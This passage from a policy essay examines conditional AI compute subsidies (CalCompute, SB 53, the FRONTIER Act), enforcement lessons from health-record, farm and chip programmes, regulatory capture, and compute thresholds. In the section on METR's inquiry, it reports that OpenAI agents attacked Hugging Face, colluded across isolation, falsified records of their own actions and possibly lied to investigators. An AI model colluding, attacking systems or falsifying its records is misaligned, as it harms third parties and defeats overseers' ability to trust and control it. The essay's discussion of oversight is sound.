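There is good evidence that CalCompute attracted at least one important ally. When the Senate passed SB 1047, Economic Security California Action (2024) mentioned CalCompute directly under the headline of its statement. Its director, Teri Olle, said the bill would encourage technology that served the public as well as corporate profits. The following April, she went to Sacramento to support SB 53 and, on the same day, a bill against algorithmic price fixing. When Newsom signed SB 53, the group's statement praised CalCompute as "a public option for computing power". The group's main concern was who controls the technology, and a bill that dealt only with catastrophic risk would have given it much less to campaign for.

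For other supporters, the evidence is weaker. Wiener's office described CalCompute as an industrial policy for start-ups and researchers, and listed start-up founders and AI researchers among SB 53's backers. Both groups could have benefited from the cluster, but many AI researchers also worry about the risks that the safety duties address. The advocacy group Oakland Privacy supported the early version, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, but that version also protected whistleblowers, which is at least as likely to explain the group's support.

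The alliance has outlasted the campaign for the law. Encode, whose main interest was safety, and the Economic Security Project are both now partners of California Compute. Joining the two causes in one bill therefore seems to have won the cluster a new supporter from the safety movement and the safety rules a supporter from outside it.

This alliance cannot explain why SB 53 succeeded, because Encode and the Economic Security Project had also backed SB 1047. It also cost the state very little. In a statement on the signing, Olle welcomed "an investment in the computing power", although the law provided no money for it. The unfunded promise won support for the bill, but the next budget did not include CalCompute.

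Subsidies for wind and solar power create companies and workers who earn their living from clean energy and can later lobby for stricter climate rules. A subsidy creates such supporters only after somebody has received it, and CalCompute may have lacked them for that reason. When the state left it out of its budget in May 2026, no laboratory was running experiments on the cluster and no start-up depended on it. A small cluster that opened early might have built more lasting support than a plan for a large one.

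### Other reasons why SB 53 succeeded

Lighter duties are the best-supported explanation for why SB 53 became law and SB 1047 did not. Newsom had objected to SB 1047's safety rules, and SB 53 left out the strictest of them. Economic Security California Action promoted the new duties as codifying "voluntary commitments already made by leading AI companies". If that description is accurate, the largest developers had to change little, so they had less reason to ask for a veto.

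Expert endorsement probably helped too, but it mattered which experts gave it. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both Turing Award winners, supported it. SB 53 drew on the advice of a group he had chosen, so a second veto would have meant rejecting his own advisers. Even this endorsement did not keep the outside audits in the bill.

Anthropic's support for SB 53 made it harder for opponents to argue that no developer could accept the rules. But a company is more likely to endorse duties it can already meet, so the lighter duties partly explain Anthropic's support. The bills also reached Newsom a year apart, and AI had become more capable in the meantime. With only two bills and so many differences between them, nobody can calculate how much each difference contributed.

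### When the added benefit drives allies away

The Great American AI Act, the federal draft of June 2026, had the opposite problem, because its preemption of state laws lost it the support of several groups that would otherwise have been likely to back its safety duties. Preemption had helped to make the draft bipartisan. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan wanted AI policy "written by both parties", as they put it in an article quoted by DLA Piper.

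Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, took much the same position as Ames. Roll Call reported that he praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but said it did not justify preempting the states. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake". His group had begun advertising against it in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, days before she released the draft.

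The draft also included programmes to prepare teachers and pupils for AI, and a research hub on how AI affects jobs, but these did not win over the groups they were meant to help. The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and the flight attendants' union gave the draft a "hard no" and called it a giveaway to the AI industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). This fits the negativity bias in the climate experiment, although the union leaders may have judged the programmes too small to be worth the loss of state laws.

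Preemption also gave groups with little interest in catastrophic risk a reason to fight the draft. Trahan's office acknowledged that the draft would override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, along with part of another on watermarking AI content. Supporters of those provisions would have lost them in exchange for safety audits.

The industry did not unite behind the draft either. NetChoice, the technology trade association, complained that the audits could expose trade secrets. Some conservatives disliked preemption itself, and Representative Chip Roy of Texas called it a "non-starter". The sponsors included the benefit developers wanted most but still faced opposition from industry, labour and safety groups.

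Dropping preemption altogether would have lost other people's support. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework can help consumers and industry only if it is a single standard that overrides state laws. Obernolte would have had little reason to support federal duties without preemption. The sponsors could realistically change only how far preemption reached.

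In July, the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act with preemption limited to the catastrophic-risk subjects that the bill itself regulates. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, then began supporting the bill because the narrower preemption had answered its central concern, according to Lori Trahan's office. A smaller concession to developers won the group's support, even though the sponsors had also dropped the research money.

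Even after the change, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that preemption would begin immediately, while the market for independent verification would take years to develop. It also worried that loose drafting might affect state laws that protect patients and consumers, and that preemption had no expiry date, unlike in the June draft.

### The case for a narrow bill

A narrow bill is easier to defend because every extra section gives somebody a reason to vote no, and opponents can attack the weakest part instead of the central idea. In Missouri, a campaigner against a state AI bill criticised its many unrelated requirements. Representative Scott Peters, who supported both federal texts, said public reaction to the June draft had helped produce "a targeted bill" in July.

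Narrow bills also involve fewer committees. Capitol Releases' *What They're Saying* describes the FRONTIER Act as an updated version of the parts of the June draft that concerned the Commerce Department. The full draft also covered schools, jobs and cybersecurity, so more committee chairs could have delayed it.

Critics of packages also argue that the duties in a narrow bill are harder to dilute. Brook, in the example, would have been happier with the cluster alone. Similarly, a sponsor who mainly wants the subsidy can accept weaker duties and still count the bill as a success. Economic Security California Action called SB 53 "groundbreaking" at the signing, after legislators had removed the audits. This only weakly supports the argument, because groups that cared mainly about safety also backed the final bill.

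Recent experience gives little reason to think that narrow bills are less likely to be weakened. The FRONTIER Act lost the whistleblower protections in the June draft. Nebraska's transparency bill had no subsidy to distract its supporters, and it still shrank to cover only chatbots. Companies will lobby against duties they dislike, whatever else is in the bill.

Narrow bills can also become broader. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August, after the hack of Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the act, wanted it to include rules on containing models. He hoped a committee would consider the bill in September. Other members of Congress still prefer a broad approach. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, announced a rival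 plan on 19 November.

Splitting a package also makes vote trading riskier for members whose preferred part comes later. A member of Congress who supported the June draft for its research programmes could have voted for them and the safety duties together. That member would now have to vote for the duties first and trust colleagues to pass the research programmes later, when supporters of the duties would no longer need the member's vote.

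## Do the conditions hold, and who ends up shaping them?

Once a package has passed, officials have to enforce its conditions on companies that know more about AI than the officials do and may sell something the government needs. Past subsidies for health records, farming and computer chips suggest that recipients usually meet conditions that are easy to measure, and that governments hesitate to take money away from a recipient they depend on. AI developers can also influence the conditions in several ways. But most specialists interviewed in early 2024 did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

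### What makes a condition believable

A condition works only if officials can see a breach, are willing to punish it and can manage without the recipient. A recipient that thinks only about money will comply when:

chance that officials notice a breach × chance that they then impose the penalty × size of the penalty > cost of complying

Suppose a laboratory gets free computing time worth $100 million and could save $10 million by skipping the safety tests it promised. Suppose also that officials notice half of all breaches. If the only penalty is losing all the computing time, officials might be so reluctant to impose it that they do so for only one in ten of the breaches they notice. The laboratory's expected loss is then 0.5 × 0.1 × $100 million, or $5 million, which is less than it saves by skipping the tests.

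Now suppose the contract lets officials take away $40 million of computing time, and they do so four times out of five. The expected loss rises to 0.5 × 0.8 × $40 million, or $16 million, so the laboratory does the tests. The smaller penalty deters more because officials are more likely to impose it.

Funders' willingness to cut off a recipient depends on what they would lose themselves. A public computing programme loses little by cutting off a start-up, since another applicant will take the computing time. Cutting off a large supplier is harder. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude, and its National Security Agency was reportedly deploying another Anthropic model during the dispute. Dependence also tends to grow after the contract starts, as staff build their work around one product. A funder therefore has the most leverage before it signs, and keeps more of it if it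 has a second supplier.

Breaches can also be hard to detect. Anyone can check whether a developer has published a safety plan, but only a skilled tester with access to the model can judge whether the plan's precautions work.

### Health records: fast adoption, slow sharing

In 2009 Congress offered American hospitals and doctors extra payments for making "meaningful use" of certified electronic health records. These extra payments came to more than $35 billion. From 2015, Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, also paid less to hospitals and doctors who did not meet this condition.

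The HITECH Act's payments increased hospitals' adoption of electronic health records. Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017), in *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains In Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption*, compared hospitals that were eligible for the payments with hospitals that were not, such as psychiatric hospitals. The share of eligible hospitals with electronic records grew by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments began and by 14.2 points a year afterwards. Among ineligible hospitals, annual growth rose from 0.1 to 3.3 points. The difference between the two changes suggests that the programme added nearly 8 points a year.

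Congress also wanted hospitals to share records and prevent dangerous mistakes, and here progress was slower.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with at least a basic electronic record system | 9% (2008) | 84% (2015) |
| Hospitals that could find, send, receive and integrate outside records | 24.5% (2014) | 29.7% (2015) |
| Average score on a test of whether systems catch dangerous drug orders | 54% (2009) | 66% (2018) |

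The sharing figures come from *Progress In Interoperability* by Holmgren, Patel and Adler-Milstein (2017), who also found that under a fifth of hospitals reported often using outside data. One reason is that the first version of the rules only required a hospital to test once whether its system could exchange information. Hospitals also had a commercial reason not to share data, because patients can switch to a competitor more easily when their records are easy to transfer.

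Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020) based the safety scores on simulated prescriptions modelled on ones that had injured or killed patients. After almost a decade, the average system still missed about a third of them.

Enforcement was loose too. Doctors reported their own compliance. When the health department's inspector general checked a sample of 100 doctors in 2017, 14 had not met the requirements. The inspector general estimated from this sample that Medicare had wrongly paid $729 million out of $6.1 billion, or about 12 per cent.

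In 2017 the software company eClinicalWorks agreed to pay $155 million to settle the Justice Department's claims that it had misled the certifiers of its software. The software was supposed to handle a full standard set of drug codes, but the department said the company had programmed in only the codes it knew the test would use. An AI developer could do something similar by training a model on a published safety test. A funder that pays for passing scores would therefore need some tests that developers cannot see in advance.

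### Farm payments: a condition that officials often waived

Since 1985, American farmers have risked losing federal farm payments if they grow crops on easily eroded land without an approved conservation plan, or if they drain wetlands to plant crops. These conditions resemble a safety requirement on a compute grant, because the farmer gets public money for one purpose and in return avoids harming others.

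It probably did a lot of good. Claassen, Breneman and colleagues (2004), in *Environmental Compliance in U.S. Agricultural Policy*, estimated that it could account for up to a quarter of the fall in cropland erosion between 1982 and 1997. That is an upper limit, because some farmers would have ploughed less anyway to save fuel and labour.

The condition achieved this despite weak enforcement. In 2003 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed the local conservation offices that checked farms and found that almost half did not carry out the rules as required. Some lacked staff, and some officials were uncomfortable policing farmers they also had to advise. GAO also found that the agency that made the payments waived 61 per cent of the penalties for reported violations between 1993 and 2001.

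A government AI institute could face the same conflict. It needs developers to share models and talk openly about problems, so its staff may not want to be responsible for ending a company's funding. One solution is to have the testers report their findings and a different office decide the penalty. But the farm programme had a similar split, and the paying agency still waived most penalties.

The value of the payments also changed from year to year. Many farm subsidies shrink when crop prices are high, which is when a farmer gains most from ploughing up fragile land. With compute subsidies, the threat of losing free computing time could weaken when chip prices fall, even if the models are just as dangerous. From 1996 until 2014, farmers could also break the conservation rules and keep their subsidised crop insurance, which had become a major form of support. The threat of losing their other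 subsidies was weaker because they could still rely on the insurance.

### Chips: when the government became a shareholder

The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in incentives for companies to make semiconductors in the United States. The Commerce Department paid grants in stages as companies reached agreed milestones. It could reclaim money from a company that broke certain terms, including limits on expanding in China. Intel won the largest grant, worth up to $7.86 billion, and had received $2.2 billion by August 2025.

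That month, the Trump administration turned the rest of Intel's grant money into shares, taking 9.9 per cent of the company for $8.9 billion. Of that, $5.7 billion came from unpaid grants and $3.2 billion from a related programme for secure military chips. Intel announced that the deal removed the repayment and profit-sharing terms attached to the first $2.2 billion. The company also no longer had to reach project milestones to get the remaining grant money. Some limits remained, such as a ban on spending the money on dividends or share buybacks.

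The government got no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so it gained little say as an owner in return for giving up much of its power to enforce the grant's terms.

The deal is defensible because taxpayers received shares instead of only a promise to build factories. Intel was also in financial trouble, and reclaiming the grants would have weakened the American company that officials most wanted to make advanced chips, so the threat of repayment was never very believable. A government that comes to see an AI developer as a national asset would have the same difficulty making such a threat believable.

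### The data-centre order that tied land to AI safety

On 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office, President Biden signed an order to lease federal land for AI data centres. *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) required the Defense and Energy Departments to find at least three sites each and to include security and testing conditions in the leases. It was perhaps the clearest American attempt to make a large benefit for frontier developers depend on AI safety.

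Companies on federal sites would have had to follow security standards for protecting model weights. They would also have signed an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, to help it evaluate the models they developed, ran or stored there. Where appropriate, they would have taken part in repeated assessments of those models' implications for national security. Other terms covered clean power, foreign investors and a plan to offer spare computing time to start-ups.

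The testing terms covered any model that ran at the site, so a developer that used federal land to serve its main product would have had to open that product to government testing. But the terms did not require a model to achieve any particular result. A developer could have cooperated fully with an evaluation, learned that its model was dangerous, and released it anyway without breaking the terms.

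Companies would have paid full market value for the land, plus the cost of environmental reviews and new transmission lines. The benefit was a suitable site and help with permits, with the aim of starting construction within a year. That could be worth a great deal to a developer short of places to build, but one with private land and power had little reason to accept the terms.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 23 July 2025, after 190 days. His replacement, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), offered federal land, loans, grants and tax incentives, but contained no AI safety terms. In *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the White House said Biden's order would have burdened data centres with "pages of DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] and climate requirements", but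 did not criticise the safety terms. Those terms may have disappeared mainly because they were in the same document as requirements the new administration disliked, which is a risk of putting many conditions in one package.

The land programme continued without Biden's conditions. Later that month the Department of Energy named four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, and prepared to invite private partners. It had not yet chosen developers, so the conditions never bound anyone there. The National Nuclear Security Administration has since picked the contractor Amentum for lease negotiations at the South Carolina site. Any lease will depend on safety and security evaluations, but these seem to cover the project rather than the AI models that would run there.

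Signed leases would have been harder to undo than an order, since a company can hold the government to a contract. But they would not have fully protected the safety terms because, as with Intel, the government and the company can agree to drop a condition that neither wants, and the public it was meant to protect takes no part in the negotiation.

### Where the idea of capture comes from

The economist George Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which works mainly for the industry's benefit. He listed four things companies want from the state: money, barriers against new competitors, rules that hold back substitute products, and fixed prices.

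A cash subsidy is less attractive to an industry than it sounds, because new companies can enter and share it. Stigler's example was the quota on imported oil, which cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. He thought oil refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash if they hadn't had to share it with newcomers.

He tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from railways. States allowed heavier trucks where more farmers owned them, where railway journeys were longer and so trucks competed less, and where roads were better. These three factors explained half of the variation in the limits for four-wheeled trucks and a quarter of it for six-wheeled ones. The first two fit his theory well, but the third fits the ordinary public-interest explanation equally well,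 because heavy trucks damage poor roads.

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. A retrospective in ProMarket argues that his most famous line "overclaims". The criticism is reasonable, because companies would not spend so much money fighting rules if industry always got the ones it wanted.

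His point about subsidies still helps explain why a large developer values preemption more than public compute, which it would have to share with universities and start-ups. His prediction about barriers to entry fits less well, since the heaviest duties in California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act fall on the largest companies and mostly don't apply to newcomers.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons why AI is especially open to capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know far more than their regulators, and a few companies control most of the resources.

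### What specialists and documents reveal about influence

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as industry influence that leads to a result that harms the public interest, which is stricter than the everyday meaning. Under this definition, a company that persuades legislators to fix a badly written rule has influenced policy without capturing it.

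In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with specialists from government, universities and civil society, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. They showed each interviewee a list of methods of influence and asked which ones mattered in AI.

| Method of influence | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by deciding which risks people discuss | 15 |
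| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 |
| Funding or supplying academic researchers | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Using technical or social status | 7 |

Most interviewees feared that companies would get weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to shut out competitors, and one of them thought it made no sense when a training run could cost a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may instead want the law to require what it already does, because it then has nothing new to pay for while its rivals have to catch up. SB 53 could be an example, since one of its sponsors described it as codifying the leading companies' voluntary commitments.

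The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before the United States had any frontier AI laws to enforce. The interviews show what informed people worried about, which is weaker evidence than a measured effect on policy.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger accusation in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, and concluded that the public should treat capture as an emergency. The study is useful as a catalogue, but its count depends on what journalists chose to report. The list also includes companies evading copyright and labour laws, which can do harm without changing any regulation.

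Evidence from written comments to federal agencies is less alarming. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups did. Universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and more law. This doesn't fit one theory of capture, which is that companies flood officials with technical material that nobody else can match.

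This is evidence against one form of capture but not against others. A developer's most valuable evidence is often unpublished test results, which would not appear as citations. The study also could not cover private meetings, which a few of the specialists interviewed by Wei and colleagues mentioned as a form of lobbying.

### Developers as authors of the rules

On 2 June 2026, two days before the Great American AI Act draft came out, OpenAI published its own plan for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI asked Congress to require safety plans, yearly outside audits, incident reports, whistleblower protections and CAISI evaluations of the most capable models before release. It also opposed giving developers blanket protection from lawsuits. The plan called for far more regulation than the industry-backed pause on state AI laws would have allowed.

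The details are more favorable to developers. CAISI could recommend changes to a model but not block its release. If CAISI ran out of staff or computing power and missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Developers would hire their own auditors, and federal law would displace state laws on the same risks.

The deadline rule would make the safety system depend on public funding. An underfunded evaluator would miss more deadlines, and each time it did, the developer would no longer have to wait for the results. OpenAI asked Congress to give CAISI enough money first, but legislators could easily adopt the deadline one year and cut the budget the next.

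The United States has already tried review deadlines in drug regulation. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return has agreed to targets for how quickly it reviews new drugs. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. A drug company whose review runs late still has to wait for a decision, whereas OpenAI's rule would let the developer proceed.

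OpenAI's plan would also have developers report incidents "involving deployed models". The following month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal experiment, and at least one of the models was internal. A law with that wording might not have required OpenAI to report the attack.

OpenAI helped set the terms of the debate but did not get everything it asked for in the FRONTIER Act. In July the act's sponsors narrowed preemption to frontier safety, much as OpenAI had proposed, but Bullock, who wanted stronger safety rules, had proposed something similar. The sponsors also gave the Commerce Secretary power to suspend a dangerous model, which contradicts OpenAI's view that developers should make release decisions.

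### Donated computing power

When the National Science Foundation launched a pilot of NAIRR in January 2024, Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and AI's effects on society. The Great American AI Act draft would have left the programme dependent on gifts like these.

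Donors can affect research without rejecting projects, because they choose which chips, software and models to give, and researchers plan experiments around what they can get. One specialist told Wei and colleagues that reliance on company infrastructure favors research useful to the company over more exploratory work. A team that needs new credits every year also has a reason not to criticize the company that supplies them. None of this proves that NAIRR's donors have changed any findings, and some of the research would not have happened without their gifts.

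The programme can limit the problem by pooling the gifts and letting an independent committee allocate them. This works well for chips but badly for access to a closed model, since only the developer can provide it and everyone knows whose model the researchers are criticising.

### Who paid for the inquiry into OpenAI's agents

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best example so far of how an outside assessor depends on the company it assesses. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI for METR, the evaluation group, and reported the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment for the work but used roughly $400,000 worth of free OpenAI credits.

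The investigators depended on OpenAI for more than money. OpenAI chose the dates that the inquiry covered, which left out related incidents during training and a later breach of its own systems. The investigators were not asked to judge OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned fixes. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators could process so much material in the time only because OpenAI raised its usual limits on how fast customers can send requests.

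The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They openly acknowledged that this pressure affected their judgement while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stood by their conclusions.

The inquiry's conclusions were unflattering. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents also worked out how to falsify records of their own actions. OpenAI invited the team back twice and gave it more data after the team pointed out gaps. The inquiry therefore produced information the public would not otherwise have had, though OpenAI decided which questions the inquiry could answer.

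The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts to read and gave much of the work to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which had taken part in the attack. According to Stan, they could not rule out that the model had lied to them. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reported their warning that relying on these agents could weaken the findings.

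Routine audits create a more ordinary conflict of interest, because the developer is the auditor's customer. Bullock thinks that under Illinois's law, little except the uncertain threat of a lawsuit after a disaster would stop companies from hiring auditors who approve everything. The June federal draft would have weakened that threat by shielding verifiers from most lawsuits. The auditors that companies promised to hire under the White House accord will have the same conflict unless the coming standards address it.

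### The state as investor

No rule stops a government from taking a stake in an AI developer, as the US government did with Intel, and ownership would give it a direct interest in the company's success. Suppose it owned 10 per cent of a developer worth $500 billion. An order that delayed a dangerous model and reduced the company's value by 5 per cent would cost the government $2.5 billion on paper. Fines of $1 million a day would take almost seven years to bring in that much.

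Officials might not care much about a paper loss on the government's shares, and the people who enforce safety rules do not usually manage those shares. Political pressure could matter more, because a president who has announced a successful investment will not want a regulator to damage it. But shares could help with safety if they came with a right to see test results or to vote against a release. The Intel deal gave the government no comparable rights, so it is a poor model for that purpose.

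### How public money can make testers more independent

The strongest reply to worries about capture is that some public spending reduces it. Tokens for twenty inquiries a year as large as METR's would cost $8 million, less than a tenth of the $100 million that the June draft authorised for CAISI. With its own budget, an investigator could pay a different developer for the AI that reads the evidence. It could also run an open-weight model on public chips, which would avoid sending one company's secrets to a rival. To reduce capture, Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for auditors, universities and think tanks. OpenAI also supports public grants for organisations that assess AI.

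However, public money does not give evaluators access to a company's data. METR needed OpenAI's transcripts as well as its credits, and only a law or the company's consent could provide the transcripts. The European Union has gone further on access. In June 2026 it set up a panel of 60 independent scientists who can warn the European Commission about a dangerous model, and a formal warning allows the Commission to investigate. A third of the panel can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. As Stan notes, the EU has still not settled who would pay for the computing power that a large inquiry needs.

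*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that a government regulator may be captured too, either by AI companies or by teachers, doctors, lawyers and other groups who might use it to protect their work from AI. The paper argues for private governance instead. But private assessors can also come under the influence of the companies that pay them, so moving the work out of government does not remove the risk of capture. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is a better reason to be cautious about relying on a single public funder, since officials who control a tester's budget could press it to be lenient with a favoured supplier or harsh with a critic.

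Several safeguards could be combined, because each one deals with a different weakness.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | A developer paying its assessor directly | Companies bargain over the size of the fees and what they get in return |
| Assigned auditors | A developer choosing the most lenient assessor | The developer still controls access to models and records |
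| Repayment clauses | A recipient keeping the money after a serious breach | Officials waive the clause to protect the recipient |
| Public grants for testers | Dependence on company credits | Legislators cut the budget or officials apply pressure |

The best evidence is for assigning auditors and paying them from a common pool. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and a suspicious number of readings were just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements.

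Auditors in that group were 80 per cent less likely to report a factory as meeting the limit when it did not, and the factories responded by polluting less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show what the pooled fee would have achieved without the repeat measurements. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also much easier than judging whether a model is safe. Gujarat had plenty of auditors, whereas very few organisations can test a frontier model, and some of them have worked with the developers for years. Still, assigning one of three qualified assessors at random would be better than letting the developer choose.

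California's proposed surcharge on verification fees would pool money for a public cluster, but developers would still pay their verifiers directly, which the Gujarat fund avoided. To copy that design, the state would have to collect the whole fee, choose the verifier and set aside some of the money to repeat a sample of the tests.

Repayment clauses suit small recipients better than large ones. Bova and colleagues showed in theory that paying a regulator in advance, with the threat of taking the money back, could keep the regulator honest. An assessment firm that had missed a violation would find it hard to resist repayment. Intel's repayment terms, by contrast, were dropped in a single negotiation. With a large developer, a funder would do better to provide computing time monthly, with each month's allotment conditional on a completed test. If the developer had not done the test, officials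 could withhold the next allotment until it did, rather than having to take anything back.

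## Does public compute spread dangerous capabilities?

A public computing programme that enforces its conditions and keeps industry at a distance could still do harm if its users build or release something dangerous. This risk has been small so far, because the best-known models from public supercomputers have been weaker than models companies had already put online. The machines the European Union plans to fund are large enough to increase it.

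### Three meanings of diffusion

People use "diffusion" for three developments that carry different risks. One is wider use of existing models. When people use a model through an app, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers, so it can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. The benefits are large but uneven. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than a tenth does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

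Some public computing projects are mainly for using AI. California's community colleges are asking the state for $21 million to develop a more independent AI network, according to KQED's *Why California's Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers*. The network would give few students an ability they could not already buy. But a college that runs a model itself also takes over monitoring for abuse.

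Diffusion can also mean that more groups are able to train models. A team that has trained one large model keeps its skills when its computing time runs out, and its members can take those skills to a company or another country. This creates experts who don't depend on a big developer. More teams also decide for themselves which precautions are enough, and some will have no safety staff.

The third development, the release of weights that anyone can download, is the hardest to undo. Nobody can recall the copies, and users can retrain a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons. A developer cannot enforce such safeguards on a model that runs on somebody else's computer. But researchers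 can examine downloaded weights directly, and a hospital can use them without sending its records to a technology company.

Lending chips to researchers does not by itself put model weights on the internet, because a university can train a model without releasing it. Companies can also release models without public help.

### How much a public supercomputer can do in 90 days

Alps, at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, is one of Europe's largest computers for open science. Its main section has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which can theoretically do up to about 10^15 calculations a second in the arithmetic used for AI training. In 2025 Swiss researchers used up to 4,096 of them to train a language model called Apertus. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Apertus* that the largest version took 6.74 × 10^24 calculations and that a team could repeat the run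 in about 90 days.

That works out at 21 per cent of the theoretical maximum. The chips reached about a third of it when everything ran smoothly, but failures, restarts and other overheads brought the average down. If one project had all 10,752 chips for 90 days at 21 per cent, it could perform:

10,752 × 10^15 × 7.8 million seconds × 0.21 = 1.8 × 10^25 calculations

This is less than a fifth of the 10^26 threshold in Californian and South Korean law. Alps would need about 17 months to reach that threshold with no other users. It would pass the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 in about 51 days.

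The table applies the same 21 per cent to other public machines, counting their chips as H100-equivalents.

| Public resource | Chips | Calculations in 90 days | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | About 5,000 | 8 × 10^24 | 8% |
| Alps | 10,752 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 18% |
| Medium EU gigafactory, first phase | 25,000 | 4.1 × 10^25 | 41% |
| Large EU gigafactory, full size | 100,000 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 163% |

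The NAIRR figure is on the high side, because a single project could not easily combine its government machines and donated cloud credits. The gigafactories are the exception. A more efficient operator could get twice as much computation out of them, which would bring even a medium site close to 10^26 in its first phase.

Alps would need seven years to match the 5 × 10^26 calculations that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

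### Why the gap is smaller than it looks

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer revealed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that many of the company's models had taken far less computing than outsiders thought. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, used less than 10^26 calculations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms.

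According to backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong forum discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, the total includes the later stages of training as well as the first. Vladimir Nesov, who replied there, thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, are probably exceptions that exceeded 10^26.

If one of the smaller Claude models took 5 × 10^25 calculations to train, Alps could perform that many in a little over eight months, and a medium gigafactory in under four. Comparing public machines with the 10^26 threshold made them look further from the frontier than they are.

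The Swiss team still could not have made a Claude model in eight months, because it does not have Anthropic's methods. The final training run also does not include the earlier experiments, which took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours. The Swiss team's model, Apertus, took around 6 million on chips at least as fast, yet V3 is much better at mathematics and programming.

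Knowing how to train a model can matter more than having another few thousand chips. This makes public compute look less dangerous, but it raises a doubt about subsidy conditions that require openness. If a recipient discovers a much more efficient training method and has to publish it, any laboratory can use it, including those a public cluster would have turned away.

The disclosure also weakens the case for relying on legal compute thresholds as a safeguard. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that a 10^26 FLOP threshold could miss capable models and had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because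 the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

A lower threshold would cover many more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028. Public clusters could add a few, but most of these models would exist without them. Apertus used a third less compute than this threshold.

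### What public computers have produced so far

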